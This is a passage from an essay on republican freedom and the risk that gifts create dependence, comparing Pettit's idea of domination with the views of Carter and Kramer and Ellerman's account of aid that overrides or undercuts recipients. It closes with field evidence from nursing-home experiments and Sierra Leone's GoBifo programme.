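The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks the recipient does lack something. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) takes up an example that goes back to the political writers of ancient Rome, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with this slave, but he can do as he likes only for as long as the master is willing. The Romans called this relationship *dominatio* however gentle the master was. Pettit concludes that freedom is the absence of domination, and that a person can lose it without anyone interfering.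 Isaiah Berlin, the best-known modern defender of freedom as non-interference, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit objects that a doorkeeper may be able to shut any of them whenever he pleases.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interference in another agent's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a worse version (the same act with a penalty attached), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. On this account, someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. They must know they have this power, but they need not use it.

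The same structure also appears among people who, unlike most slaveholders, are givers. A *Prospect* review of one of Pettit's books describes the example of Nora and her husband Torvald, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald has enormous power over Nora and denies her nothing, but everything she enjoys is a gift he could stop giving.

### Two farmers with the same options

Suppose two women farm neighbouring plots of the same size, with the same soil and the same share of water from a canal. Inés has a title to her land and a water right that a court will enforce. Marta farms with the permission of a landowner who charges her nothing and has never refused her anything. The two women might well have done the same things last year and turned down the same options.

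The difference affects their plans. Inés can plant walnut trees, which take years to bear, without wondering what the landowner will think of her by then. She can vote against his brother for mayor. Marta may rightly decide that he wouldn't mind, but she has to consider it every time.

Pettit gives the example of an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. The employer provided only the job, but has power over both the job and the worker's speech. In the same way, the landowner who gave Marta a field gained some control over her vote. This is more serious than the possible loss of the field, because the threat of taking back a gift can affect choices the recipient could already make before receiving it.

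Pettit objects most strongly to this kind of power when it is over *basic liberties*, the choices that people need to live well in their society, such as moving house, speaking and associating with others. He also sets aside deference that comes from hoping to win someone's patronage. The landowner therefore does not dominate a woman merely because she flatters him in the hope of getting a plot, since he threatens nothing she already has. He plausibly does dominate Marta, who feeds her family from the plot. The boundary is blurred, since a household can gradually come to live on a favour that began as a welcome extra. A village committee that loses its say over an agency's spare money is worse off, but it has lost much less than a family that loses its home.

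### Is it only the probability that matters?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a rival view, on which other people make you unfree by preventing you from doing things. They deny that it overlooks the kindly master. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) account for him by counting the combinations of actions that a person can perform together or one after another, and weighting each possible interference by how probable it would be if the person tried to act.

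On this method, the two farmers' lists were never the same. Marta can farm her plot, and she can vote against the landowner's brother, but she may be unable to do both. If there is a fair chance that the landowner would evict her for that vote, she is to that extent less free than Inés, even if she never casts it. A kindly master may also change his mood, sell the slave or die, so the slave is usually much less free than other people. Carter and Shnayderman concede that a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else if the master were almost certain never to interfere whatever the slave did, sell him, or die without arranging the slave's release. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", particularly because such a master would also have to refuse to free the slave now.

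Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, describes a man who is strong enough to mistreat everyone around him but so diffident and reclusive that he will almost never do it. His neighbours don't flatter him or change their behaviour because of him. Kramer argues that Pettit has to say the recluse has severely curtailed their freedom, and that this description distorts the situation.

Pettit replies that there are two separate reasons to worry about a powerful person. One is the chance of mistreatment, which shrinks as the person becomes more trustworthy. The other is being under that person's power, which remains true however small the chance of mistreatment becomes.

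Pettit can answer Kramer's example more easily if the recluse lives under ordinary laws, because the police would pursue him if he attacked anyone, so he cannot interfere at will. The example is strongest where no law can reach the recluse. It then seems odd to say that his neighbours have lost most of their freedom while living exactly as they please. They might still want a law, but perhaps only because they can't be quite sure he will leave them alone, which is a worry about probability.

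The probabilities leave out standing, the right to demand a justification. If the landowner's men come to move the fence, Inés can demand that they justify it before a judge, while Marta can only ask the landowner to reconsider. This difference exists today and would remain even if it were certain that he would never send anyone. Whether it counts as a difference in freedom depends partly on how we define the word. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, remarks that two definitions of freedom can yield equivalent judgements either because they pick out the same thing or because they pick out different things that usually occur together. Standing and safety seem to fit the second case.

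For a giver deciding how to arrange a gift, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A one per cent chance of eviction each year adds up to about 18 per cent over twenty years, which would matter to anyone planting walnut trees. Marta also cannot inspect the character of the landowner or his heirs. Carter and Shnayderman quote Kramer's advice that the best way to reduce the use of oppressive powers is typically to stop people from accumulating them, and Pettit would hardly object to that.

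The two views differ where the available protection is poor. If the local judges take bribes, Inés's title may be worth less than Marta's thirty years of good relations with the landowner. Carter and Kramer can therefore advise Marta not to give up his goodwill for a worthless document. Pettit would find domination in both arrangements, which is true but gives her less help in choosing. Counting probabilities also shows who is most exposed to a power that officials hold over everyone. In criticising a theory closely related to Pettit's, Carter and Shnayderman compare a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota with a Muslim student of nuclear physics from Pakistan, both living under the USA Patriot Act. Officials have the same powers over both, but the student has much more to fear.

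### Everyone's power depends on someone

Inés depends on other people too. Her title has value because registrars, judges and police officers choose to respect it. Kramer argues that officials acting together could remove anyone's opportunities, if necessary by killing the person, and that they refrain only because they do not wish to. If depending on other people's wills makes someone unfree, then nobody living under any legal system is free to do anything. Carter and Shnayderman give a domestic example, in which a man called Mark can nap at home only because his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife, lets him.

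Mark's wife would go to prison for attacking him, whereas a master could attack his slave and go unpunished. On Pettit's account, she does not dominate Mark because she cannot act with impunity. Carter and Shnayderman accept that Pettit can give this answer but think its drawbacks are too great. A stabbing takes away someone's freedom whether or not the attacker is punished. And if mere possibilities count, there is always some possibility that a group will seize the state and do as it likes to everybody.

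Pettit's recent answer to this last point is that an agent who exists now and could interfere in your life has power over you. If such an agent merely might come into being, you have something to worry about, but nobody dominates you yet. In his example, someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to leave, the customers already dominate the newcomer as a group. Strangers scattered across a city who would each gladly join in don't dominate the newcomer, because they don't know of one another.

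This rules out imaginary conspiracies, but officials, unlike scattered strangers, are organised and know what they could do together. Thomas Simpson raised a version of this problem against Pettit. He argued that the people have to control the state to stop it from dominating them, but a people united enough to do that would seem able to dominate any one of its members. Lovett and Pettit try to answer this objection in *Preserving Republican Freedom*.

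I doubt that any definition can remove this dependence, but it comes in degrees. Pettit's 2024 chapter says that domination varies with how severe the available interference is, whether the power comes from a passing opportunity or a lasting advantage, and how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful person to use it. The landowner can take back Marta's field just by telling her, while an official who wanted Inés's field would need a clerk to alter the register and a judge to ignore the change. The clerk or the judge might refuse, and all three might go to prison.

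### Revocable, but not at pleasure

If that is right, the revocability claim has to be narrower. Somebody could take back almost any power, so the fact that a giver could do so is no objection to the gift. The objection is to *unchecked* withdrawal, where nobody can overrule the giver and the giver would lose little by withdrawing.

Suppose an agency may close a village committee only if an independent panel finds that committee members have stolen money, and only after six months' notice. The committee's power is revocable, and the villagers may welcome this, because a thieving treasurer is a bigger danger to them than the agency is. Now suppose a different agency promises never to interfere but has to countersign every cheque. Its promise is more generous, but the villagers are far less secure because the agency can block any payment by refusing to sign.

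Pettit's rule of thumb, the eyeball test, is that people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the others' power to interfere. Some of the New Haven parents failed this test, admitting that they hesitated to raise problems in the council for fear of antagonising their child's teacher. The teachers couldn't remove them from their seats, but they still graded the students and awarded course credits. A giver who wants to know whether recipients can speak freely therefore has to look beyond the terms of the gift to everything else the recipients need from the same people.

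### Ways to check a giver

An enforceable *right* is the most familiar check on the giver. It lets someone other than the giver make the final decision, so its value depends on whether the recipient can reach that person, pay for the case and get the ruling carried out. It also shifts part of the recipient's dependence to a higher authority, since a legislature that reserves council seats for women can later withdraw the quota.

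The content of the right matters as much. Carter and Shnayderman point out that the law permits most of us to do many things that others may lawfully obstruct. For example, Mark may take a nap, and his neighbour may mow the lawn next door even if the noise keeps him awake. The New Haven council's authority over policy was largely of this kind, since it could discuss whatever it liked while teachers made the decision elsewhere. A rule barring the school from spending anything until the council approved the budget would have put a duty on the teachers and given them a reason to explain the figures.

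Pettit thinks that social norms and the prospect of losing other people's respect can restrain the powerful, as law can. An agency that would be ashamed to tell its donors why it had abandoned a village has less discretion in practice than its contract gives it, but this protects the village only while the donors are paying attention.

*Transferring ownership* goes further, because it leaves the giver nothing to withdraw. But the giver can no longer correct a mistake, which is one reason agencies prefer to pay in instalments. The giver may still keep day-to-day control after the transfer. If a village owns its pump but only the agency's engineer can mend it, the agency still decides in practice whether the village has water. The new owners can also use their control against others. A committee that holds the title to the common pasture can exclude a poor family from it as easily as the agency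 could, so the transfer may need rules on how the committee treats its neighbours.

*Exit* limits a giver's power if the recipient can leave without losing much. Pettit reports that the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who prefers to base the complaint on inferiority rather than domination, considers an unequal relationship less objectionable when people can easily escape it. An employer who can fire anyone on a whim has little power over a worker with two other job offers, but a great deal over one in a town with a single factory. Recipients can nearly always refuse a gift, but refusing isn't a real exit if it means going back to having nothing. Marta is free to give up the field, but she would need another one to have a usable exit.

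Some people cannot leave. Oberdiek (2008), in *Republicanism and Political Theory*, reviews a chapter in which the philosopher Marilyn Friedman objects to treating dependency as a vice, since every child depends on adults and most people will depend on carers at the end of their lives. She wants to arrange such relationships so that everyone in them benefits and there are as few opportunities for abuse as possible. She would count only actual or attempted interference as domination, because she thinks that condemning the mere possibility of interference would condemn too many legitimate relationships. That seems too narrow for an old man whose carer could stop his meals, because he has reason to keep quiet about his treatment before she attempts anything. He cannot walk out, but an inspector who visits without warning, or a daughter who telephones every evening, gives him some of the protection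 that being able to leave would.

*Several independent sources* of funding protect a recipient without any court. Suppose a committee has a single donor, who has a one in ten chance of pulling out each year. If three donors each pay a third instead, and each has the same chance of leaving independently of the others, the chance that the committee loses all its funding in a given year falls to one in a thousand. The chance that it loses at least one donor is about 27 per cent, so it suffers small losses more often, and its average loss stays the same. But no single donor can close it down, and a donor who threatens to leave over a decision has much less leverage.

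The donors must actually be independent. If each knows that the others will follow when one withdraws, they are in the position of the customers in Pettit's café, and the committee in effect depends on a single patron. The sources must also be able to replace one another. A village that gets its pump from one agency, its diesel from another and its permit from the district has three givers, any of whom can cut off the water. If each has the same one in ten chance of withdrawing in a given year, the village has a 27 per cent chance every year of losing its supply completely. It would be safer with a second supplier of diesel than with a fourth kind of help.

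## How help can weaken the person helped, and how it can avoid doing so

A village with several independent donors and an honest court is fairly safe if a donor changes its mind. But it can still become less able to look after itself, as the endowed village did when its people stopped meeting once a hired manager ran the works. The dependence claim predicts this loss, and David Ellerman, formerly of the World Bank, has tried for about twenty-five years to explain how it happens.

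In *Helping People Help Themselves*, Ellerman (2001) asks how an outsider can assist people who are meant to be acting for themselves. He thinks most help fails in one of two ways. Help *overrides* when the helper deliberately imposes a plan, using instructions, conditions and rewards that replace the recipient's own reasons. It *undercuts* when the helper, often without meaning to, gives people a reason to stay in need. In *External Assistance to Autonomy* (Ellerman, 2025), he adds that the more effective direct help is, the more it will override or undercut.

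### Three projects on one hillside

Maize farmers in a steep valley lose soil every rainy season. An agency's agronomist concludes, correctly, that they should build stone terraces. The agency pays households by the metre to build walls that follow the agronomist's drawings, and sells cheap seed only to those who take part. The walls go up quickly. Then the payments stop, a storm knocks gaps in the walls, and nobody repairs them.

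This is overriding help. Ellerman (2007), in *Helping self-help*, compares such a helper to someone in a helicopter above a maze who can see the way out and uses directions, rewards and penalties to push the people below towards it. He argues that people who do something only to receive aid will do it badly and will not keep it up, so the project isn't justified just because terraces are a good idea. The farmers have also had no practice in deciding where a wall should go. So far they have only failed to gain anything, but the project has weakened them if they used to lay lines of stones on their own initiative and now won't do it unpaid.

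A different agency arrives after a drought and promises to top up every household's harvest to ten sacks, which is what a family needs for the year. This prevents hunger in the drought year. But if the promise becomes permanent, a household that harvests seven sacks receives three, and if it spends the winter building walls and harvests nine, it receives one. It ends up with ten sacks either way, so it gains nothing from the winter's work.

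Ellerman calls this undercutting moral hazard, the insurance term for what happens when people with generous cover stop taking precautions. It comes from tying aid to the harvest, not from the size of the gift. If an agency gave every household three sacks regardless of its harvest, the wall-builders might work a little less because they were richer, but their work would still gain them two sacks.

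A third agency begins by walking the fields. Several households already lay stones along the slope, but the lines are crooked and the water breaks through. The agency lends them a simple level and some handcarts, pays for two farmers to visit a valley where such walls have stood for years, and leaves the households to decide where to build. Ellerman quotes the economist E. F. Schumacher, who thought the best slogan for aid was to find out what people are trying to do and help them do it better.

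Two of Ellerman's tests of whether people want a project come from insurance. Recipients can pay a serious share of the cost, like a patient's co-payment, or finish the first stage alone before any money arrives, like a deductible. In the valley, the households might build on one slope unaided, and the agency would then pay half the cost of the next. It should accept labour as their half, since requiring cash would favour households that already had it.

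Ellerman also gives an example of money that enables without directing. A father gives his daughter 100 dollars with no conditions, and she spends 50 of it on the bus to visit her uncle and aunt. She evidently wanted to go and lacked only the fare. If he had given her the money on condition that she went, nobody could tell whether she wanted to go or only wanted the money.

Ellerman says this works only at first. Once people in the next valley hear that an agency pays for stone lines, they will start laying stones to attract the agency. As the agency gets better at spotting such projects, applicants get better at disguising them. He concludes that an organiser often does best to bring no money, and points to the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, where civil rights and labour groups came to plan and to learn from one another. However, those groups were already organising, and advice alone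 does not enable a farmer without a cart to move stone.

The committee that chose between a well and a road falls somewhere between the second and third projects. Ellerman discusses similar arrangements in a chapter of *Capacity for Development* (Fukuda-Parr, Lopes and Malik, 2002). Governments set up "social funds", special agencies that pay for nearly all of a project that villagers pick from a menu. Supporters call this demand from below. Critics reply that villagers who ask a central agency for a gift are not governing themselves, and that the fund draws talented staff away from the ministries. They also object to evaluations that compare villages with and without a grant, because more money buys more wells. A fairer comparison would give the other villages the same sum to spend on the best alternative.

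### How can anyone be taught to think for themselves?

Philosophers of education had already met this difficulty in teaching. The German Kantian philosopher Leonard Nelson described it to an audience in Göttingen in 1922. Nelson (1929), in *The Socratic Method*, takes the aim of education to be a person who acts on their own insight and does not let outside influences settle what they do. But teaching is an outside influence, so a teacher apparently has to influence pupils into not being governed by influence. Nelson said that educators must solve this paradox or give up. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle later asked how a teacher could initiate a pupil's initiatives, and answered that a teacher cannot. He gave the example of coercing a boy called Tommy into doing spontaneous things: "Either he is not coerced, or they are not spontaneous".

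The contradiction arises only if having an ability and using it are treated as the same thing. If a teacher dictates an essay to a pupil, the thoughts in it are the teacher's. But if the teacher taught the pupil to write at six, the essay she writes at sixteen is her own, even though she could not have written it without those lessons.

Nelson's own solution is similar. He points out that every mind is always under outside influence and could not develop without it. He allows the teacher to stimulate a pupil's judgement and forbids only influence that determines what the pupil concludes. Over time, pupils should come to guide themselves instead of relying on the teacher's supervision.

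Ellerman's best illustration comes from the cybernetics writer Ross Ashby. A father has ten minutes to teach his child the meanings of English words. He can explain a few words, or he can show the child how to use a dictionary. After the dictionary lesson the child knows no new words, but can go on to learn more than the father had time to explain. The child can now learn words without the father's help, just as the treasurer learned to balance the books alone.

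The paradox holds only for the small part of Freire's claim that is true by definition, which is that a choice someone else dictates is not the recipient's own. This rules out much bad help, including the agronomist's drawings if they were meant to make the farmers plan for themselves, but it allows even heavy-handed teaching. Parents may force a child to practise scales for years, and at twenty the child improvises for pleasure. Ryle is right that they could not have forced the improvising, but the forced practice helped cause it. Ellerman compares using rewards to produce self-directed action to shining a flashlight to get a better look at darkness. The comparison fits attempts to command spontaneity on the spot, but it does not show that farmers whom an agency pays to build walls this year will refuse to build them next year.

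A more extreme doctrine, which Ellerman traces to Augustine, holds that nobody ever teaches anybody anything, because pupils must look within themselves to judge whether what they hear is true. If that is right, it applies as much to a pupil copying down the date of Waterloo as to one arguing with Socrates, so it cannot be a reason to prefer one kind of teaching to the other.

Nelson's kind of help was slow and demanding. He gave no answers and asked no philosophical questions of his own. If the students had no questions, he waited. He ignored mumbled remarks and let the class become thoroughly lost before asking them to find their way back to the original question. One ethics seminar spent a semester reaching agreement that its opening question, whether it is stupid to act morally, was badly put. Nelson also admitted that the method works only with students who bring a disciplined will,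 which they must have acquired from their earlier education. Presumably that discipline came partly from a more direct kind of upbringing.

### Indirect help and Mill's test

Ellerman uses the term "indirect" for help that avoids both failures. Such help changes the conditions in which people act and leaves the acting to them. The idea comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought the best help changes people's circumstances so that they can help themselves. Ellerman (2000), in *The Indirect Approach*, says that helpers can at most bring people to a threshold, and that people make the results their own by doing the rest.

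John Stuart Mill proposed a test for this when he wrote about relief for the poor. Assistance should give people a better hope of succeeding by their own efforts, rather than "substituting itself for the person's own labour, skill, and prudence". The level and the handcarts meet this test, but a hired crew that built the terraces while the farmers watched would not.

Read literally, the test is too strict, because most useful help saves somebody labour. A pump replaces hours of carrying water, and few people miss the work. A more sensible test is whether people would need the displaced ability if the help stopped, or would mind losing it for its own sake. Villagers could go back to carrying buckets if the pump broke, but if an official had shared out their canal water for twenty years, they would find it harder to relearn how to do it themselves in a dry month.

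Mill thought that people stop trying even more surely when they have no hope of success than when they are certain to succeed without effort. He also thought that help rouses people in despair to effort, so he did not mean the test as a reason to give little. A family that has eaten its seed corn, for example, will not work harder at planting because help is withheld.

He wanted people who received relief to end up worse off than those who managed without it. The promise to top up harvests to ten sacks breaks this rule, since a family that harvests seven ends up with as much as a neighbour who harvests ten. The agency could instead make up half of any shortfall. A household that harvested seven sacks would then finish with eight and a half, and one that harvested nine would finish with nine and a half, so harvesting two more sacks would leave a household one sack better off. But a household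 that lost nearly everything and harvested two would finish with six and go hungry.

To feed everyone and still reward work, the agency has to spend more. It could give ten sacks to a household with no harvest and subtract half a sack for each sack harvested. Every household would have enough and would be half a sack better off for each sack it harvested, but the agency would be sending grain to families that harvested up to twenty sacks. Mill accepted the cheaper solution, a guarantee against starvation that stayed well below what an independent labourer could earn. He wanted the law to provide it because private charity gives too much in one place and leaves people to starve in another.

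### Eight ways of being a helper

In practice, agencies do many things at once. *Empowerment and disempowerment in community development practice* (Toomey, 2009) describes eight roles that development workers play. Toomey calls four of them traditional (rescuer, provider, modernizer and liberator) and four alternative (catalyst, facilitator, ally and advocate), and says she has simplified them on purpose.

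Rescuers and providers mostly risk undercutting. A rescuer brings emergency food and medicine, which people may need to survive. But if food arrives where no famine threatens, it lowers demand for local crops, farmers grow less, and the next shortage is worse. This hurts even farmers who received no aid, so changing the terms for recipients would not fix it. A provider builds schools or sponsors children, and outsiders largely devise and pay for these projects. Toomey cites a case study from Peru in which such projects led local people to think their own efforts were inadequate and to wait for donors. They may also have been right that waiting would bring them more, in which case the remedy is to change what donors reward rather than what villagers believe.

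Modernizers and liberators are more likely to override the people they help. Lenders who attach conditions to their loans and promoters of new farming methods are both modernizers in Toomey's sense. She reports that the Green Revolution helped double yields in much of South Asia, but that falling prices reduced many small farmers' incomes. Liberators side with the poor against their oppressors but, like Freire's educator, may overrule what the poor say about their own lives.

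A catalyst starts something, sometimes by accident, and leaves others to carry it on, as when a researcher asks villagers a question they had never considered. A facilitator brings people together and helps them organise. Toomey's example is the Sarvodaya movement in Sri Lanka, whose members arrive without a plan in villages that have invited them. An ally works alongside people as a friend, and an advocate campaigns for their cause.

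These labels do not guarantee good behaviour. Toomey allows that an advocate may never have met the people concerned, and such an advocate can easily campaign for something they do not want. A facilitator who presses village leaders to admit women to meetings overrides the leaders with an outside standard, though she may well be right to, since the women might otherwise have no say. A provider, by contrast, can pay for a school that parents designed and already run. It is more useful to ask who chose each action's aim, who gets practice from doing it, and whether people lose the help when they do better.

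### Emergencies, lasting need and excuses for giving less

None of this is a reason to withhold food in a famine. Ellerman accepts short-term relief but objects to its long-term effect on incentives. In his chapter for Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, he says that relief for people who can help themselves needs a time limit. Whether they can help themselves matters more than the limit. A refugee family whose host government forbids it to work may need food for ten years, and cutting off the food in the third year would not teach the family to support itself.

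Ellerman also concedes that direct delivery can work for vaccines and mosquito nets. He calls these special cases and complains that agencies treat them as a model for everything. The complaint is reasonable where an agency wants to change how a ministry works, but special cases can still be urgent, because a child who dies of malaria can't develop any capacities.

Some people cannot become independent, however well anyone helps them. A woman with advanced dementia will not learn to cook again, so her carer does not make her less independent by cooking her dinner. The carer can still override her by choosing her clothes when she has a preference. Even with people who have severe disabilities, helpers have to consider each ability separately, because a man who cannot dress himself may be able to manage his money.

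A more worrying objection is that comfortable people can use the argument as a respectable reason to keep their money. Ellerman's language sometimes invites this, as when he writes that "Charity corrupts; long-term charity corrupts long term." But he rejects withholding all aid, which he compares to having no insurance, because that ends moral hazard but leaves people uninsured. Anyone who proposes to withhold help on these grounds ought to show that the recipients would become more capable without it, and take into account what they would suffer in the meantime. The person making the decision rarely suffers if it is wrong. Toomey remarks that a development worker whose project fails can quit and go home, but the people it was meant to help already live there.

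One of Ellerman's own examples shows how the diagnosis can mislead. The railway-car manufacturer George Pullman built a company town with libraries, parks and a gymnasium, required his workers to live there, and could not understand their ingratitude when they went on strike in 1894. The reformer Jane Addams compared Pullman to King Lear, and Ellerman presents the story as one of benevolence that ignored the need for autonomy. That is part of the explanation, but Pullman had also cut wages during a depression without lowering rents. More money would have met this complaint, and encouraging the workers to be self-reliant would not have resolved it.

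### Steering people without telling them

Indirect help has its own danger, because a clever helper can use it to get people to do what the helper wanted all along. Ellerman draws on the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who recommended the indirect approach in every sphere of life, but Liddell Hart's observation that hinting at a bargain sells goods better than asking people to buy is advice on getting one's way. Ellerman also praises the old Taoist idea that under a wise ruler people prosper and say they did it themselves, although they are at least partly mistaken, since the ruler played a part. Nelson described the Socratic teacher's method as an "art of forcing minds to freedom", and the editor of an online edition of his lecture comments that the form of an answer is often already implicit in the question.

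The best way for helpers to avoid manipulating people is to be open about their aims. The agency in the valley can tell everyone that it hopes to see more stone walls and will pay half the cost, and the offer works just as well. A scheme that would fail if the farmers understood its purpose is manipulation, however gentle it looks. It also helps if helpers hold back. Ellerman admires Eugster, a union organiser who volunteered in a Black community near her home and drew back whenever people seemed to be acting to please her.

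Helpers cannot be neutral about everything. Ellerman concedes in a footnote that the project people choose for themselves might be to raid their neighbours, so the helper has to judge whether to support it. She can refuse and explain why. Her refusal puts some pressure on them, but they know about the pressure and can argue with her.

### Whether incentives really backfire

Ellerman's claims that walls built for pay will collapse once the pay stops, and that long relief makes people idle, are empirical. His evidence is mostly the testimony of experienced people. The economist Albert Hirschman observed that governments which adopt policies to win aid tend to carry them out half-heartedly. Robert Marjolin, the French architect of the Marshall Plan, warned in 1952 that continued American money was weakening Europe's will to put its finances in order. The aid wound down soon afterwards, so nobody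 found out whether he was right. Ellerman also notes that official agencies played little part in East Asia's success but were heavily involved in Africa, where results were poor. Since agencies send aid to places that are already struggling, this comparison is weak evidence of what the aid did.

In Ellerman's reading, set out in the 2001 paper, eight thinkers from different fields, including Dewey, Hirschman, Freire and the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, share the same principles of helping. Helpers should start from where people are, see the situation through their eyes, leave them in charge, and neither impose help nor give it as a benevolent gift. Ellerman takes the thinkers' agreement as a reason for confidence in these principles, but he chose the eight himself, and they did not all work independently. Hirschman, for example, borrowed Rogers's "client-centered therapy" as a model for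 aid officials.

He also describes an exception that points to a different rule. Conditions attached to aid work well, he says, when they require a government to abolish a tax, because taxpayers are glad to comply, but badly when a new law needs officials and citizens to change their habits. This suggests that what people do after the reward ends depends on whether the new arrangement suits them, regardless of why they adopted it. Farmers who built terraces purely for the money have good reason to mend them if the harvest doubles by the third year, while farmers who built them out of conviction may let them fall if the walls take up good land and save little soil.

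An agency could find out by randomly assigning valleys to two groups, paying for walls in one and matching the farmers' own contributions in the other, then counting how many walls were standing five years after it left. To detect undercutting, it would instead need to measure how much people work and earn while support continues and after it ends. Researchers have measured something close to this in trials of asset and cash grants.

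## What lasts after the giver leaves: field evidence

To find out whether farmers keep mending their walls, somebody has to go back to the valley years after the agency has left, and also visit a similar valley that it never helped. Few researchers have done quite this, but some have followed nursing-home residents, villages, women councillors and very poor households for years after giving or observing help. (Experiments that take AI tools away from their users have a similar design on a shorter timescale.)

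The second valley matters because people nearly always do less once help stops, whether or not the help has weakened them. Researchers often report that a gain "faded", by which they usually mean that the people who had help were no longer ahead of the others, not that they had fallen behind.

### Choices and visits in two homes for the elderly

Langer and Rodin (1976, *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*) suspected that many nursing-home residents are frail partly because they have almost nothing to decide. They tried to reverse this in a home in Hamden, Connecticut. According to the World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, they chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. The administrator then told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves, and those on the second floor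 that the staff were responsible for them. Fourth-floor residents chose a plant to look after and decided which night to see a film. On the second floor, nurses watered the plants and the staff set the film night.

Three weeks later, by the researchers' ratings, 93 per cent of the fourth-floor group had improved and 71 per cent of the second-floor group had declined. Rodin and Langer returned after eighteen months and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents as healthier and more active, and 7 of the original 47 had died, compared with 13 of 44 on the second floor.

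Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) overstates how strongly the difference in deaths suggests that plants and small decisions lengthened residents' lives. If the treatment had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Rodin and Langer had to publish a correction because their original calculation had made the result look much stronger. The study also compared only two floors, so a kinder nurse on one or a bout of flu on the other could account for some of the difference. About half the residents did not answer the question about how happy they were.

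Richard Schulz's experiment, also published in 1976, had a very different long-term result. Schulz randomly divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten, and students visited three of the groups for about two months. The first group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted, the second could not decide but knew the times in advance, the third had visits without warning, and the fourth had none. By the end of the two months, residents who could control or predict the visits were healthier and more active than the others. After the visits stopped, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents three times, between 24 and 42 months later. They reported in 1978 that the two groups that had gained had declined steeply, while the other two had stayed much the same.

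Schulz and Hanusa attributed the contrast to what each experiment had encouraged people to believe. The Connecticut administrator told residents that they were capable of looking after themselves, and they could go on believing this in everything they did. Schulz's residents had control over one student's timetable, and that control ended when the student left.

This may be right, but the studies also differ in a simpler way. The Connecticut residents could keep their plants and go on making decisions, so the follow-up is evidence of how well a continuing arrangement worked, and very little evidence of what survives the end of one. Schulz took away a visitor whom lonely people had come to expect. Their decline is a good reason not to start such visits without a plan for ending them, but they may have declined because they lost company, not because they lost any ability.

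In Schulz's experiment, residents who only knew when the student would come did about as well as those who decided when, so this experiment does not show that control itself helped either. With ten people in each group, it could easily have missed a small advantage from control, but the result suggests that a reliable giver may provide much of the benefit without handing over any decision.

### Committees and buildings in Sierra Leone

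The village committee from the earlier examples has a close counterpart in Sierra Leone. After the civil war of 1991 to 2002, the government and the World Bank started a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio). It used *community-driven development*, in which a donor pays for projects but lets villagers choose and run them.

Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, studied 236 villages. A computer assigned half to the programme and half to receive nothing. Each village in the programme got grants worth $4,667, about $100 per household, which it spent on things like latrines, school repairs, seed and training in carpentry. A facilitator lived in the area and worked in each village roughly one day a week, for a total of about six months of help over three and a half years. The programme spent about as much on training, organising and supervision as it did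 on grants.

The rules required villages to include people whom the chiefs usually left out. One of the three signatories to the bank account had to be a woman, and the programme released each instalment only when a village could show that women and people under 35 were taking part. Facilitators counted how many of them came to meetings and spoke. Before the programme, 59 per cent of the men who attended a village meeting said they had spoken at it, compared with 29 per cent of the women.

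Attendance during the programme could not show whether anything had changed, because villages needed it to get the money. Casey and colleagues therefore set the villages tasks around the time the programme ended. One offered every village six vouchers for building materials, each worth about $17 if the villagers added $33 of their own. A village could profit from all six by reselling the materials, so the only difficulty was getting people to contribute. In another task, the researchers offered each village a choice between batteries and salt, watched from outside the group, and noted who spoke.

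Villages from the programme raised no more money than the others, and their women were no more likely to attend community meetings or voice an opinion at them. But the villages had more and better public buildings and more trade, and their households owned more. Casey and colleagues also found that chiefdom officials had as much control over the new committees as over similar bodies in other villages. The programme had not tried to sideline the chiefs, who control land and labour, run the local courts, and can levy fines. As with the New Haven council, new members gained places in meetings, but the existing leaders kept control.

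The voucher result also counts against the dependence claim. If years of grants had taught villagers to wait for a donor, the villages that received grants should have raised less than the others, but they didn't. The test is imperfect because a voucher is itself an outside offer, and villages used to dealing with donors may have known better how to use one.

### Eleven years after the start

Researchers went back to all 236 villages in 2016. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, found that what the villages had built lasted better than what they had organised. Inspectors looked for twelve kinds of working public facility, such as a well, a market or a floor for drying grain. Villages in the programme had an average of 3.7 in 2009 and 3.5 in 2016, while the others had 2.7 and 2.5. For comparison, an earlier study in Kenya found that nearly half of the wells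 built by one European donor had stopped working within a decade.

Many of the committees disappeared. In 2009, 46 per cent of villages outside the programme had a development committee, and villages in the programme were about 40 percentage points more likely to have one. By 2016 the difference was 17 points. Programme villages' lead in having a village bank account and a written development plan had also shrunk a great deal, and members of the local ward committee no longer visited them more often than other villages. People seem to have used these arrangements to run the projects but found little use for them afterwards.

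Trade followed a different pattern. On a count of five signs of local prosperity, such as small shops and new businesses, programme villages rose from 2.8 to 3.3 and the others from 2.3 to 3.0. The programme's effect faded only because everyone was getting richer and the villages without it were catching up.

The long follow-up also slightly revised the bleak result about institutions. On an index of trust, collective action, women's inclusion and similar outcomes, villages in the programme were ahead by about 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average village from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The corresponding figure for buildings, trade and project management together was 0.2, enough to move it to about the 58th. There were also hints that programme villages responded slightly better to the 2014 Ebola epidemic, for example by passing by-laws. Other economists have reanalysed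 the 2009 data and found some positive effects on institutions even then.

It is hard to tell from this evidence what lasts after a giver leaves, because the giver never fully left. A second phase from 2010 gave another $1,300 each to 60 programme villages that were not chosen at random, and the staff stayed on the government payroll until at least 2016. Casey and colleagues think villages got very little practical support after 2012, but the extra grants may still have kept some committees going. The 2016 researchers also lacked the money to interview individual households again, so they learned more about village facilities, such as wells, than about whether individual women felt able to speak.

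### Participation from outside and from within

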